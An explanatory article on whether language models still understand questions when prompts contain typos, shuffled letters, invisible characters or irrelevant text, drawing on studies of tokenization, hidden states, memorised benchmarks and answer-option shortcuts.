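# Do language models still understand a question when the prompt is noisy? What token entropy and hidden states can show

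## How a language model reads a question, and what noise changes

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a prompt (the text a user supplies), it computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, adds one piece to the end and repeats. It answers questions the same way. Prompt noise is any change to the text of a prompt that nobody intends as a change to the question, such as a mistyped letter, a lost word or a pasted sentence on another subject. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) cites an estimate that over 40% of real inputs to such models contain typing errors or grammatical noise. Models often answer noisy prompts correctly, but it is harder to establish whether they still understand the question. Researchers have tried to find out by measuring what happens inside the model while it processes the noisy text.

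In an example from David and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answers "What is the capital of France?" with Paris. When the question names "Crance" instead, the model replies that the user probably meant France and again answers Paris. But when the same researchers mistyped single letters in longer prompts, the internal state at the damaged token turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average. That change may be harmless, or the correct answer may hide a real loss. Telling which is true requires knowing what the internal state is and how a typo affects it.

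### From text to tokens

For most language models, a separate program called the tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are often whole words and otherwise parts of words. It replaces each token with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary, so the model receives numbers rather than letters. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists vocabularies from about 33,000 entries (Mistral 7B) to 256,000 (Gemma 2 9B).

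Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Tokens to Words* that the usual method of building a vocabulary keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones, so "unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness". The splits follow letter statistics and often ignore grammar. In an example from *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024), Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and it splits "Hawaii" into two tokens but "hawaii" into four. Even clean prompts are therefore full of oddly split words, and any model that handles ordinary English has had a lot of practice at putting them back together.

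If a typo turns "for" into "fir", the wrong word probably has its own entry in the vocabulary, so one token replaces another. (The 43 to 56 degrees above come only from typos that left the number of tokens unchanged.) Usually, though, the misspelling has no entry, and the tokenizer builds it from shorter ones. "Crance" might become "Cr" and "ance". *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "apple" scrambled to "apepl", which may reach the model as "ap", "e" and "pl". These splits add up over a whole prompt. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, keyboard typos lengthened one school mathematics problem from 48 to 63 tokens.

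Noise that no human reader would notice fragments words most thoroughly. Zhuo and colleagues inserted an invisible Unicode control character after every visible character. The word "the" looks the same on the screen, but the tokenizer splits it into six tokens, one for each letter and one for each invisible character.

Researchers can also change how a text is split into tokens without changing the text itself, for instance by feeding a model "table" as two tokens when its vocabulary has the whole word. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) compares this manipulation with typos, which change the visible text and usually its segmentation too. The comparison separates two possible causes of trouble, wrong letters and unfamiliar segmentation.

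### Layers, attention heads and the next token

The model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises all of them. The vector at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state. *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) describes the vectors as the means by which layers communicate. Llama 2 7B, the main model studied in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026), has 32 layers, and each vector has 4,096 numbers. If "What is the capital of France?" is split into seven tokens, one for each word and one for the question mark, the model computes 224 hidden states (32 × 7) in reading it.

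Inside a layer, attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and the weights add up to one. It then adds information from those positions to the token's vector in proportion to the weights. After that, a feed-forward network updates the vector at each position separately. The smallest GPT-2 model, an older system that researchers still use because it is easy to analyze, has 144 heads, twelve in each layer.

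Heads draw only on the current token and earlier ones. In the clean question, the hidden states at "capital" therefore contain nothing about France. At "France" the heads can bring in "capital" and "of", and at the end of the prompt they can collect whatever the reply needs. There the model converts the last hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function known as softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

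p(v) = exp(l(v)) / Σ exp(l(u))

Here l(v) is the score of token v, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The resulting probabilities add up to one and form the next-token distribution. A token that scores two points higher than another is about 7.4 times as probable. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability should be on "Paris".

In the misspelt question, every hidden state up to and including "of" is the same as in the clean run, because later tokens can't affect it. The difference starts at "Crance". If the tokenizer splits the word in two, the model has to combine the pieces, and it does this mostly at the second. Busigin and Pinter studied this process by splitting correctly spelt words in two. In Llama 2 7B, they traced it mainly to a single early layer, where a few attention heads carry a weak signal from the first piece to the second and the feed-forward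 network merges that signal with what is already there. Across twelve models, the process took up between the first 6% and the first 30% of the layers.

A model does not always put a split word back together, even when every letter is correct. When the researchers split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted sensible continuations such as "technology". When they split it into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started a new word.

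Typos make it harder for a model to recover a word from its pieces. Kaplan and colleagues cut common words into two to five pieces and compared the hidden state at the last piece with the vectors in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary table. In the best layer, the closest entry was the original word in more than 80% of cases. When they misspelt the words by swapping, deleting or inserting a letter, the figure fell to about 40%. A miss does not necessarily mean that the model failed to recognise the word, since a hidden state can carry a word's meaning without lying closest to that word's entry.

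In the "Crance" example, the noise also changed the output. The model answers the clean prompt with "The capital of France is Paris." It answers the noisy prompt with the same sentence after a remark that begins "I think you meant", so the two replies differ from the first word.

### Kinds of prompt noise

The noise described so far is in the text of the prompt. Researchers also add noise directly to a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the text. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) randomly set activations to zero or added random noise to them, while leaving the prompt unchanged.

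Studies classify the many kinds of prompt noise differently. For comprehension, the most important factor is how the noise affects the information a reader would need.

| Kind | The question after noise | Main effect on information |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | What is the capital of Crance? | Destroys a little |
| Scrambled letters | What is the catipal of Fnarce? | Rearranges |
| Inserted characters | What is the capital of F·r·a·n·c·e·? (each dot marks an invisible character) | Buries |
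| Replaced or dropped words | What is the of France? | Destroys |
| Shuffled order | capital What France the is of? | Rearranges |
| Added irrelevant text | Um, my cousin has moved to Lyon. What is the capital of France? | Buries |

A typo that substitutes or deletes a letter removes information, and whether a reader can recover it depends on the rest of the prompt. If the prompt calls for a country, "Crance" can be read as "France" because few country names look like it. But a mistyped number is still a valid number, as Zhu and colleagues point out, so nothing in the text reveals the error and no person or model can undo it. The number of edits per word also matters. Zhu and colleagues alter one character in each chosen word, while the typo procedure of Zhuo and colleagues deletes one character, substitutes one, swaps two neighbours and inserts one, all in the same word, which may leave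 little of a short word intact.

Scrambling the letters within a word keeps all of them. "A bero tskea 2 tsolb of uelb frebi" is hard for a person to read, but it has the same letters as "A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber". Swapping two neighbouring letters also keeps every letter, so it belongs in this category, although most studies classify it as a typo. Digits are again the exception, because swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, and the original number can't be recovered from 84 alone.

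Inserting characters leaves the original letters in order, with noise between them. But when Zhuo and colleagues inserted the letter "A" instead of invisible characters, the tokenizer often merged it with its neighbours into new tokens, so the original letters were no longer separate from the noise.

The effect of changing whole words depends on the procedure. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, delete words at random, which removes information. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, replace words with random ones, which also adds false evidence. They also test synonyms, the gentlest kind of replacement, though a procedure that ignores context can pick a synonym for the wrong sense of a word such as "capital". Homophones imitate speech recognition errors by replacing one real word with another, and Zhu and colleagues found that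 theirs did not fragment the text at all.

Depending on the question, shuffling the word order can be harmless or make the meaning unrecoverable. Chan and colleagues permute the tokens within a stretch of text, which keeps every token but changes the order. The shuffled words in the table can be rearranged into hardly anything but the original question. But "Is France larger than Spain?" and "Is Spain larger than France?" contain the same words, so shuffling removes the only difference between them.

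Irrelevant text leaves the question intact, but the model has to separate it from the added text. This text ranges from fillers such as "um" and "you know", which Zhu and colleagues insert at natural pauses, to the longer background passages that Zhuo and colleagues put in front of mathematics problems. Because the weights of an attention head add up to one, any weight on the extra tokens leaves less for the question.

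### The noise rate

The noise rate is the share of units in a prompt that the noise procedure changes, so it means little unless the unit is given. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, a rate of 30% can refer to characters, words or tokens, and for shuffling it refers to the length of the stretch they permute. Zhu and colleagues count words. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) sets its rates per character for five kinds of noise and per word for homophones. Some procedures also restrict which units are eligible. Zhuo and colleagues do not change words of one or two letters, and *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* counts only tokens that contain a letter to change. For invisible characters, Zhuo and colleagues give a count rather than a share, from one to three per visible character.

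A 10% noise rate changes a short question much more when it applies per character than per word. "What is the capital of France?" has six words and 30 characters, counting spaces and the question mark. A rate of 10% per character changes three characters on average, and these can fall in three different words, half of the total. A rate of 10% per word, applied to each word independently, leaves the question unchanged more than half the time.

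Tokenization widens the gap between character noise and word noise. At a rate of 10%, Tao and colleagues found that changing one character altered between 2.7 and 3.7 tokens, depending on the tokenizer, while dropping one word altered between 1.0 and 1.7. Character noise at this rate disturbed the token sequence six to ten times as much as word deletion. Counting altered tokens does not make the two fully comparable, because for an equal disturbance of the tokens, a word edit still moved the model's representation of the text about three times as far as a character edit. This would make sense if losing a word removes more meaning than misspelling one.

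## What counts as understanding a question

A model that answers "What is the capital of Crance?" with Paris gives the user the right answer, but so would a program that replied "Paris" to every prompt. The answer alone can't show whether the model understood the question. Comprehending a question means recovering what it asks and letting that determine the answer. Nobody can observe this directly, but anyone can edit a prompt and see what happens to the answer, which gives three conditions to test:

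- Stability: the answer stays the same under meaning-preserving edits, after which a competent reader would still take the question to ask the same thing.
- Sensitivity: the answer changes under meaning-changing edits, after which the question asks something else, however small the edit.
- Dependence: the answer depends on the words that carry the question, such as "capital" and "France".

Stability depends on the content of the answer rather than its wording, so the extra remark in the reply to the "Crance" question doesn't count against the model. Testing sensitivity requires edits that change the correct answer. Replacing "capital" with "largest city" changes the question but doesn't test sensitivity for France, because the answer is Paris either way.

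Each condition is too weak on its own. The program that always replies "Paris" is perfectly stable because no typo can change its answer, so by stability alone it would count as understanding every noisy prompt. A program can also be sensitive without understanding the question. It could turn the exact letters of the prompt into a number and use that number to pick a city from a list. Changing "France" to "Spain" would almost certainly change the city, but so would adding a comma.

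A program can also depend on the right words but use them incorrectly. Suppose it registers which words occur in a question but not their order. Its answer to "Is France larger than Spain?" depends on both country names, but it must give the same answer to "Is Spain larger than France?", for which the correct answer is the opposite.

Dependence matters even when a model is both stable and sensitive, because a test can give the answer away somewhere outside the question. Suppose a multiple-choice test asks for the capital of France, with the options Lille, Lyon, Nice and Paris, and the capital of Spain, with the options Bilbao, Madrid, Malaga and Seville. A program that always picks the biggest city gets both right. Typos in the question don't affect it, and its answer changes when the tester switches countries, because the options change too. The tester can find out that the program ignores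 the question only by deleting the question and getting the same answers.

### Knowing, noticing and rewriting

A model can understand a question and still get it wrong. If it answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital and "the dollar" when asked for its currency, whether or not the prompt has typos, it has understood both questions but lacks the fact that Canberra is the capital. So a wrong answer to a noisy question is hard to interpret unless the model answers the clean version correctly.

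Noticing errors in a question is also different from understanding it. An ordinary spellchecker underlines "Crance" but cannot answer the question. A language model might point out the misspelling and then choose the wrong country, or recover "France" without mentioning the error.

Correctly rewriting a noisy question doesn't prove that a model understands it either, since a spelling corrector can turn "Crance" into "France" without understanding the question. When researchers ask a model to rewrite a noisy problem before solving it, a good rewrite shows that the model can recover the text, but not that it does so when it answers the noisy problem directly.

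### Which words a system relies on

Researchers were testing for dependence before large language models became common. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, examined three neural networks, each built for one task: answering questions about images, tables or paragraphs. They used attribution, which divides responsibility for an answer among the words of the question. Their method, integrated gradients, compares the real question with an empty one while leaving the image, table or paragraph in place:

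IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα

Here F is the probability of the system's answer, x is the list of numbers that represents the question, and x′ is the list for the empty question. As α rises from 0 to 1, the input changes from the empty question to the real one. At each point, the derivative measures how strongly a small change in number i would affect the probability. The integral averages these effects over all values of α, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the total change in number i. The attributions add up to the difference in probability between the real question and the empty one, and a word that never affects the output gets an attribution of zero.

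The image system correctly answered "very" when asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building". Only a few words, including "how" and "bricks", had high attribution. The researchers then changed words with low attribution, and the system still answered "very" when asked how spherical the bricks were or how fast the bricks were speaking.

In every test question, the researchers kept only the words that had most often come out as important. When "color" was the only word kept, the system retained more than half of its original accuracy of 61.1%. Most of that came from the images, though, since it retained 44.3% of its original accuracy with no question at all. In another test, the researchers replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun such as "childhood" or "tweet". The system gave the same answer as before to 75.6% of the questions it had originally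 answered correctly.

The same system failed on edits that should have made no difference. Putting "in not many words" in front of each question cut accuracy from 61.1% to 32.5%. When a question counted as correct only if the system answered it correctly with each of three such phrases, accuracy fell to 19%. These phrases were made of words with high attribution. Three equally empty phrases made of words with low attribution, such as "tell me", left accuracy at 46.9%. This difference is good evidence that the system relied on the words with high attribution.

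The accuracy of the table system, which turned each question into a series of operations on the table, fell from 33.5% to 3.3% under similar phrases. Some of its correct answers had little to do with the question. Asked which nation earned the most gold medals, it selected the first row, which was correct only because the table listed nations in order of rank. On altered versions of the tables, its accuracy was 23%.

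For the paragraph system, the researchers looked at 1,000 cases with a misleading sentence added to the paragraph. The added sentence failed to mislead the system 63% of the time when it lacked a noun or adjective with high attribution in the question, and 40% of the time otherwise.

These networks were small by current standards, and their failures are weak evidence about models in use today. The image system also had to choose one of 3,000 fixed answers for every question, so it couldn't reply that bricks don't speak. The results still show that one system can be both unstable and insensitive, because adding a meaningless phrase changed its answers while replacing the subject of the question usually didn't.

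### Edits to ignore and edits to follow

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, put a similar contrast to six leading language models of mid-2025, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They took 50 programming problems from LeetCode, a website for practising coding interviews, and edited each one in up to ten cumulative steps. There were three families of edits:

- Deletion removes 10% of the remaining tokens at each step.
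- Jargon replaces an everyday word with an obscure technical one, such as "characters" with "graphemes".
- Flips swap a word that the task turns on, such as "max" for "min".

The models wrote 11,853 programs. The researchers ran each one against the tests for the original problem, so a pass means that the model solved the original problem. They also ran the edits both with the descriptive name of the function that the model had to write and with the neutral name "solved" in its place.

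| Edit | What the program should do | Passes, name kept | Passes, name replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Stay the same while enough text remains | 85% | 65% |
| Jargon | Unclear | 56% | 46% |
| Flips | Change | 46% | 34% |

When the function name was kept, deletion caused almost no additional failures, since the models already failed between 8% and 15% of the problems before any editing. Removing a tenth of what remains ten times leaves about 35% of the prompt, which is too little to state most problems in full, though Ismailov and Asanova describe the final step as a loss of 90%. Flips had a larger effect, but 46% of the programs still solved the original problem. The models that reason at length before answering did no better. They passed the old tests slightly more often after jargon edits, and about as often after flips.

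The other 54% count as having adapted to the flip, which is generous because a program that fails the old tests may contain a bug rather than solve the new problem. The researchers wrote no new tests to check whether these programs solve it. The study therefore gives a rough measure of how often models stick to the old problem, but little evidence of how often they understand the new one.

Even solving the original problem isn't always a mistake. If the text asks for the minimum profit but the function is still called "maxProfit", the prompt contradicts itself, and a programmer might reasonably assume "minimum" is the error. Replacing the name removes that contradiction, and the pass rate after flips drops to 34%. But a sentence that differs by one word from a famous problem can still look like a typo, and only the user knows whether it is one.

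The jargon results are weaker evidence. In the case Ismailov and Asanova describe in detail, the task is to count the segments in a line of text, where a segment is an unbroken run of non-space characters. When they replaced "characters" with "phonemes" (units of sound) and then "morphemes" (units of meaning), all six models still split the text at the spaces. The old program is arguably still correct, because the number of unbroken runs between spaces is the same whatever the runs consist of, but Ismailov and Asanova treat the result as a failure to adapt.

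The study has a clearer result about noticing, which is that an edit can visibly change a model's explanation of a problem without affecting its solution. For the reasoning models, Ismailov and Asanova measured how far each written explanation had moved from the explanation for the original problem. Among the explanations that had become noticeably different, more than half came with code that still passed the original tests.

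These models would have looked highly robust if they had been tested only with deletion, and testing only flips would not have shown how little text they needed. If a model still solves a problem correctly after most of the text is deleted, the missing information must have come from somewhere else.

### Right answers without the question

A model's correct answer may come from memory. Public test problems circulate online, often with solutions, and can end up in training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for this by giving Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model, only the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 problems. The model reproduced the missing 40% word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct final answer in 53.6%. With only the first 40% of the text, it still answered 41.2% correctly, compared with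 72.2% for complete problems.

A similar model, Qwen2.5-7B, was given only the opening "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It filled in the rest of the problem, about which powers equal 2²⁴, and then solved it. It could not have worked out that number from the opening by mathematical skill alone.

Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Llama 3.1 8B restored the rest in only 3.8% of cases. It answered 2.4% of the shortened problems correctly, but this figure means little because the model answered only 1.6% of the complete problems in the same setup. Two editions of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, offer a better comparison. On the 2024 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered four of 30 correctly with either the full text or only 40% of it. On the 2025 problems, which were newer than the model's likely training data, it answered five of 30 with the full text and none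 with 60% or less. These are small numbers, but they fit the much larger MATH-500 result.

Recall can make a model seem better or worse at understanding noisy questions than it is. A model that recognises a problem from a few intact phrases can answer correctly, or rewrite the problem perfectly from memory, however badly the rest is damaged. But recall can also fail when the prompt's format changes. When Wu and colleagues wrapped the 60% fragments in the standard chat format, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 53.6% to 20.2%. If typos disrupt recall in a similar way, accuracy could drop under noise even though the model understands the question as well as before. Newly written problems avoid both difficulties. Wu and colleagues generated theirs automatically, as random arithmetic expressions of up to 20 steps.

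The options in a multiple-choice question can help a model find the answer even without the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, removed the questions from three standard tests and showed four open models only the four options. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, the models scored higher than they would have by always choosing the most common answer letter, which is close to chance. Llama 2 70B did best, choosing the right option 58.5% of the time on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning that involves picking the most sensible continuation of a text.

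Memorisation was not the main explanation. The researchers kept the question but put the correct option in all four positions, so that only a model that had memorised the answer letter could do well. They also left the options blank or removed them. Scores rose above the baseline in only one case, and only slightly. HellaSwag has a simpler weakness. People wrote the correct continuations and a model wrote the wrong ones, so style may reveal the answer.

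In other cases the models seem to have worked out what the question was. Given the options "carbon deposits", "volcanic materials", "strike-slip faults" and "bowl-shaped craters", Llama 2 produced a question about the results of an asteroid impact and chose the craters. The original question was about how scientists identify places where meteoroids have struck. Balepur and colleagues checked 43 science questions for which Llama 2 had chosen the correct option and produced a question that one of the options could answer. Its question matched the meaning of the original in 42% of them, compared with 28% of 100 cases not selected for success.

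Whether this counts against a model depends on the purpose of the test. It is sensible to use the options to make sense of a garbled question, much as a reader uses "capital of" to make sense of "Crance". But if an experiment adds noise to the question and leaves the options clean, it should compare the model's score with its score when it sees only the options. On HellaSwag, a model that kept 58% accuracy under heavy noise might have got nothing from the damaged text. The four models are old, and newer ones may be better or worse at guessing from the options, but the comparison takes little compute.

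### Behaviour or internal organisation

Stability, sensitivity and dependence are all conditions on behaviour, and some philosophers doubt that behaviour is ever enough for understanding. Ned Block imagined a system that stores a reply to every possible input in a table. It could meet all three conditions by storing "Paris" under every misspelling of the France question and "Madrid" under every misspelling of the Spain question, but many people would still deny that it understands anything.

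*Machine understanding*, by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, distinguishes accounts that define understanding by what a system can do from accounts that define it by the system's internal structure. It compares two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up stored measurements and gets 83% of a test right. The other calculates the distance from Newton's laws, ignoring air resistance, and gets 76%. Someone who cares only about test scores will say the first program understands falling better, while someone who cares about internal structure will choose the second because it represents how distance depends on time.

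Defenders of the behavioural view can reply that the test was too narrow, since the first program would fail if asked about a time that isn't in the table. Chen and colleagues cite the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that grasping how things are connected means being able to answer "what if things had been different?" Meaning-changing edits test this ability on a small scale, but even a short question has far more possible edits than anyone can try.

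Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, defend the internal view. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections and look for it at three levels. A model has conceptual understanding when it links many descriptions of one thing to a single internal representation. It understands the state of the world when it connects such representations into facts and keeps track of changes. Principled understanding requires a compact procedure that replaces many memorised cases.

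One of Beckmann and Queloz's main examples of tracking changes is a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without receiving the board or the rules. Researchers found a record of the current board in its hidden states. When they altered this record, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board, so it was using the record to choose its moves. Near the end of a game, however, it seemed to rely less on the board and more on simpler rules of thumb. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that sophisticated and shallow mechanisms coexist in the same model. If so, whether a model understands questions in general may matter less than which mechanism produced its answer to a particular prompt. Noise could plausibly change how much the model relies on each.

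In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) challenge claims that researchers have found beliefs, desires or intentions inside language models. Much of their argument also applies to understanding. One of their examples is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it for practical purposes, as a lawyer might accept a client's innocence during a trial. Both states guide action, and both could leave the same trace in a model's hidden states. To tell them apart, researchers have to observe behaviour in many contexts, because the two states differ in how they vary across situations. Friedman and Duede think that behaviour has to come first, though they don't reject internal methods.

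Researchers also disagree about meaning itself. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) identifies five positions, which differ partly over whether a model's words get their meaning only from their relations to other words or also refer to things in the world. Experiments with noisy prompts mostly don't need to settle this, since they compare how a model handles a damaged question with how it handles the intact one.

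The problem Friedman and Duede raise applies to hidden states. Suppose a researcher finds a trace of "France" in the hidden state at "Crance". The model may have identified the country the user meant, or it may only have detected that the spellings are similar. One way to tell is to put "Crance" in a prompt where the context clearly calls for a different word, and check which word the model's answer is based on.

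## How much noise the answers survive

Stability is the easiest of the three conditions to measure. Researchers add noise to the questions in a standard test and count how many the model still answers correctly. Zhuo and colleagues did this with GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. The model has to produce a whole number rather than choose from a list of options, but it might remember the answers because the problems have been online since 2021.

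The researchers originally wanted to make cheating in online exams harder by adding invisible characters to the questions. A student who copied a question would copy those characters too, and they might confuse the model. Many models coped surprisingly well, and the researchers extended the tests to typos and shuffled letters, which they applied to between 30% and 100% of the words with at least three letters. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last two columns show results with one and three invisible characters after every visible one.

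| Model | Clean | Typos, 30% of words | Typos, all words | Shuffled, all words | One invisible | Three invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 74.8 | 16.0 | 90.4 | 88.5 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 69.0 | 11.9 | 82.6 | 82.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8 | 50.3 | 3.3 | 71.6 | 66.3 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 48.2 | 1.1 | 40.7 | 43.4 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 62.5 | 6.9 | 35.8 | 10.0 | 1.1 |
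| Qwen3-8B | 93.2 | 45.9 | 2.0 | 14.0 | 18.8 | 0.7 |

DeepSeek-Reasoner and DeepSeek-Chat are the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, but only DeepSeek-Reasoner writes out its reasoning before answering. The Qwen3 rows show results with reasoning mode off. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and the figures apply only to them.

The six rows are within about three points of each other on clean problems. With every word shuffled, they range from 90.4% to 14.0%, so a good score on clean text poorly predicts how a model will handle damaged text. The ranking of models also depends on the type of noise. Llama-3.1-70B beats Qwen3-30B by 14 points when 30% of the words have typos, but loses by 33 points when one invisible character follows each visible one.

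Typos did more damage than shuffling at the same rate in every row. DeepSeek-Reasoner lost four points when the letters in every word were shuffled, and almost 20 when 30% of words had typos. A shuffled word is an anagram, and most anagrams have only one sensible solution in context. The typo procedure makes four edits to each word it changes, which can make the word impossible to recover. A person might well fail many of the problems in which every word has typos, and a wrong answer isn't a sign of poor comprehension when the text no longer determines the question.

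Zhuo and colleagues suggest that models tolerate shuffled letters because of rotary position embedding, which encodes neighbouring positions similarly. The order of letters within a word could then have little effect on attention heads. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-8B use the same method and still fall to 35.8% and 14.0%.

The researchers also added invisible characters to 100 contest problems from Luogu, a Chinese programming site. With three invisible characters for every visible one, DeepSeek-Reasoner's score fell from 60.8 to 40.8, a somewhat larger relative loss than on GSM8K.

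### Broken tokens and wrong letters

A typo puts wrong letters into a word and usually also breaks it into unfamiliar tokens. To isolate the second effect, Zhuo and colleagues left the text clean and fed it to the models one character per token. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 95.6% to 93.0%, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 93.6% to 88.3%. Splitting words into tokens at random points also did little harm. Only the smallest models' scores dropped sharply, with Qwen3-0.6B falling from 58.9% to 24.0%.

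A large model can read a problem letter by letter. Llama-3.1-70B solves 88.3% of problems read this way, but only 10.0% when an invisible character follows each letter, so the added characters must cause most of the drop in accuracy.

Added characters reduced Qwen3-30B's accuracy more when they were varied or when the tokenizer merged them with their neighbours. With three invisible characters after each visible one, accuracy was about 67% when the researchers repeated a single invisible character throughout, and under 3% when they drew at random from all 256 characters of this type. Inserting one letter "A" after each character cut accuracy to 3.2%, which was worse than inserting two, because the tokenizer fused many of the single letters with their neighbours. When the researchers forced one token per character, inserting one letter was no longer worse than inserting two.

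Zhu and colleagues put more weight on the splitting itself. In their data, the degree of fragmentation was the best single predictor of whether noise turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Llama-3.1-8B solved 69.4% of clean GSM8K problems, 66.2% with neutral words added, and 64.2% with keyboard typos that brought the prompt to the same number of tokens. Swapped letters fragmented the text just as much, but the model still solved 68.2%.

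These losses are also oddly small. In the main experiment, with the same model and 10% of words again altered, accuracy fell from 69.8% to 51.8% with keyboard typos and to 42.0% with swaps. The comparison also can't separate the effect of fragmentation from that of wrong letters, because typos introduce both. Zhuo and colleagues' control is more informative. Llama-3.1-8B lost 13 points when they split every word into single characters, so splitting one word in ten should lower its accuracy by far less than 18 or 28 points. Fragmentation is probably mostly a sign of wrong letters, not the main cause of the lost accuracy.

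Tao and colleagues studied the role of tokenization without looking at answers. They gave 18 open models clean and noisy versions of 1,000 sentences and compared the next-token distributions, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS = ½ Σ p(v) log[p(v)/m(v)] + ½ Σ q(v) log[q(v)/m(v)]

Here p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities of token v after the clean and the noisy text, m(v) is their average, and the sums run over the vocabulary. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and log 2, about 0.69, when they have no token in common.

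At a noise rate of 10%, the average divergence was about 0.30 for random character changes and 0.17 for dropped words. Models also differed more from one another under character noise. Tao and colleagues tracked 1 − JS as the noise increased and measured the spread between the models' curves relative to their mean. It was 2.0% for dropped words and 4.8% for character changes, which they attribute to differences between tokenizers.

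A large divergence doesn't imply many wrong answers. Among the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, divergence under character noise rose from 0.306 at 3 billion parameters to 0.362 at 72 billion. Llama 2 7B, one of the older models, had the lowest divergence of any model. But in Zhuo and colleagues' tests, larger models in a family usually kept more of their correct answers. Perhaps a larger model makes sharper predictions from clean text, so noise can change them more even when the model can still recover the question.

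Tao and colleagues also trained four smaller models to judge how similar two sentences are, using the same recipe for each. One read single characters and the other three read ordinary tokens. With 10% of characters changed, the character model kept 70% of its score on clean text, while the others kept 49% to 55%. Tokenization therefore explains part of the loss, but the character model still lost 30%.

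### Writing the question out first

A model can write out a clean version of a noisy question before solving it. Zhuo and colleagues sorted the responses of Qwen3-30B, with reasoning mode off, by whether the model wrote out the clean problem correctly, did so with errors, or went straight to the solution. When the prompt had one invisible character after each visible one, 22.4% of responses contained a correct rewrite, and 93% of those responses reached the right answer. Another 44.9% contained a faulty rewrite, and 28% of those reached the right answer. The remaining 32.7% had no rewrite, and 33% of those reached the right answer.

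The gap between 93% and 33% doesn't prove that rewriting helps, because the problems a model can restore correctly may simply be the ones it reads most easily. Changing the prompt is a better test. When the researchers told the model to remove the meaningless characters first, accuracy rose from 43.4% to 66.0%, and with a worked example of a rewrite it reached 78.8%. The instruction also mentions that the text contains invisible noise, which may account for some of the gain.

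Llama-3.1-70B gained even more from a worked example, which raised the share of problems it solved from 10.0% to 50.8%. Without the example, it went straight to the solution in 95.1% of cases. The model could recover far more of the text than it did by default.

With typos and shuffled letters, which are visible, Qwen3-30B rewrote most problems unprompted. The researchers therefore compared an instruction to rewrite with an instruction not to:

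| Noise | No instruction | Must rewrite | Must not rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, 30% of words | 48.2 | 48.7 | 47.6 |
| Typos, 70% of words | 12.2 | 9.1 | 14.5 |
| Shuffled, 30% of words | 71.6 | 76.0 | 68.8 |
| Shuffled, 70% of words | 51.3 | 51.8 | 43.1 |
| Shuffled, all words | 40.7 | 34.5 | 35.0 |

For moderate shuffling, accuracy was seven to nine points higher when the model had to rewrite the problem than when it was not allowed to. Rewriting did not consistently help with typos. Zhuo and colleagues count 30% typos as a case where rewriting helps, but the difference is 1.1 points, or about 15 problems out of 1,319.

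The last column matters more for comprehension. Even without a rewrite, the model solved 68.8% of problems with 30% of the words shuffled, so much of the repair seems to happen inside the model. The model could still repair some of the text in writing despite the instruction, because a solution also restates parts of the problem. One of the researchers' examples of a response without a rewrite begins by stating that a robe requires 2 bolts of blue fiber.

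They found another sign of internal repair in how the model rewrites text. It writes "the" as one token instead of copying "t", "h" and "e" in turn, even after a worked example that goes letter by letter. They conclude that the model has already recovered the word when it starts to write it.

Qwen3-30B sorted the responses itself, so the sorting is less reliable than these accuracy figures. When every eligible word had typos, it labelled 16.2% of all responses as containing a correct rewrite, but only 3.3% of those reached the right answer. The model solves 94% of clean problems, so it should solve nearly all the problems it rewrites correctly, and most of those labels are probably wrong.

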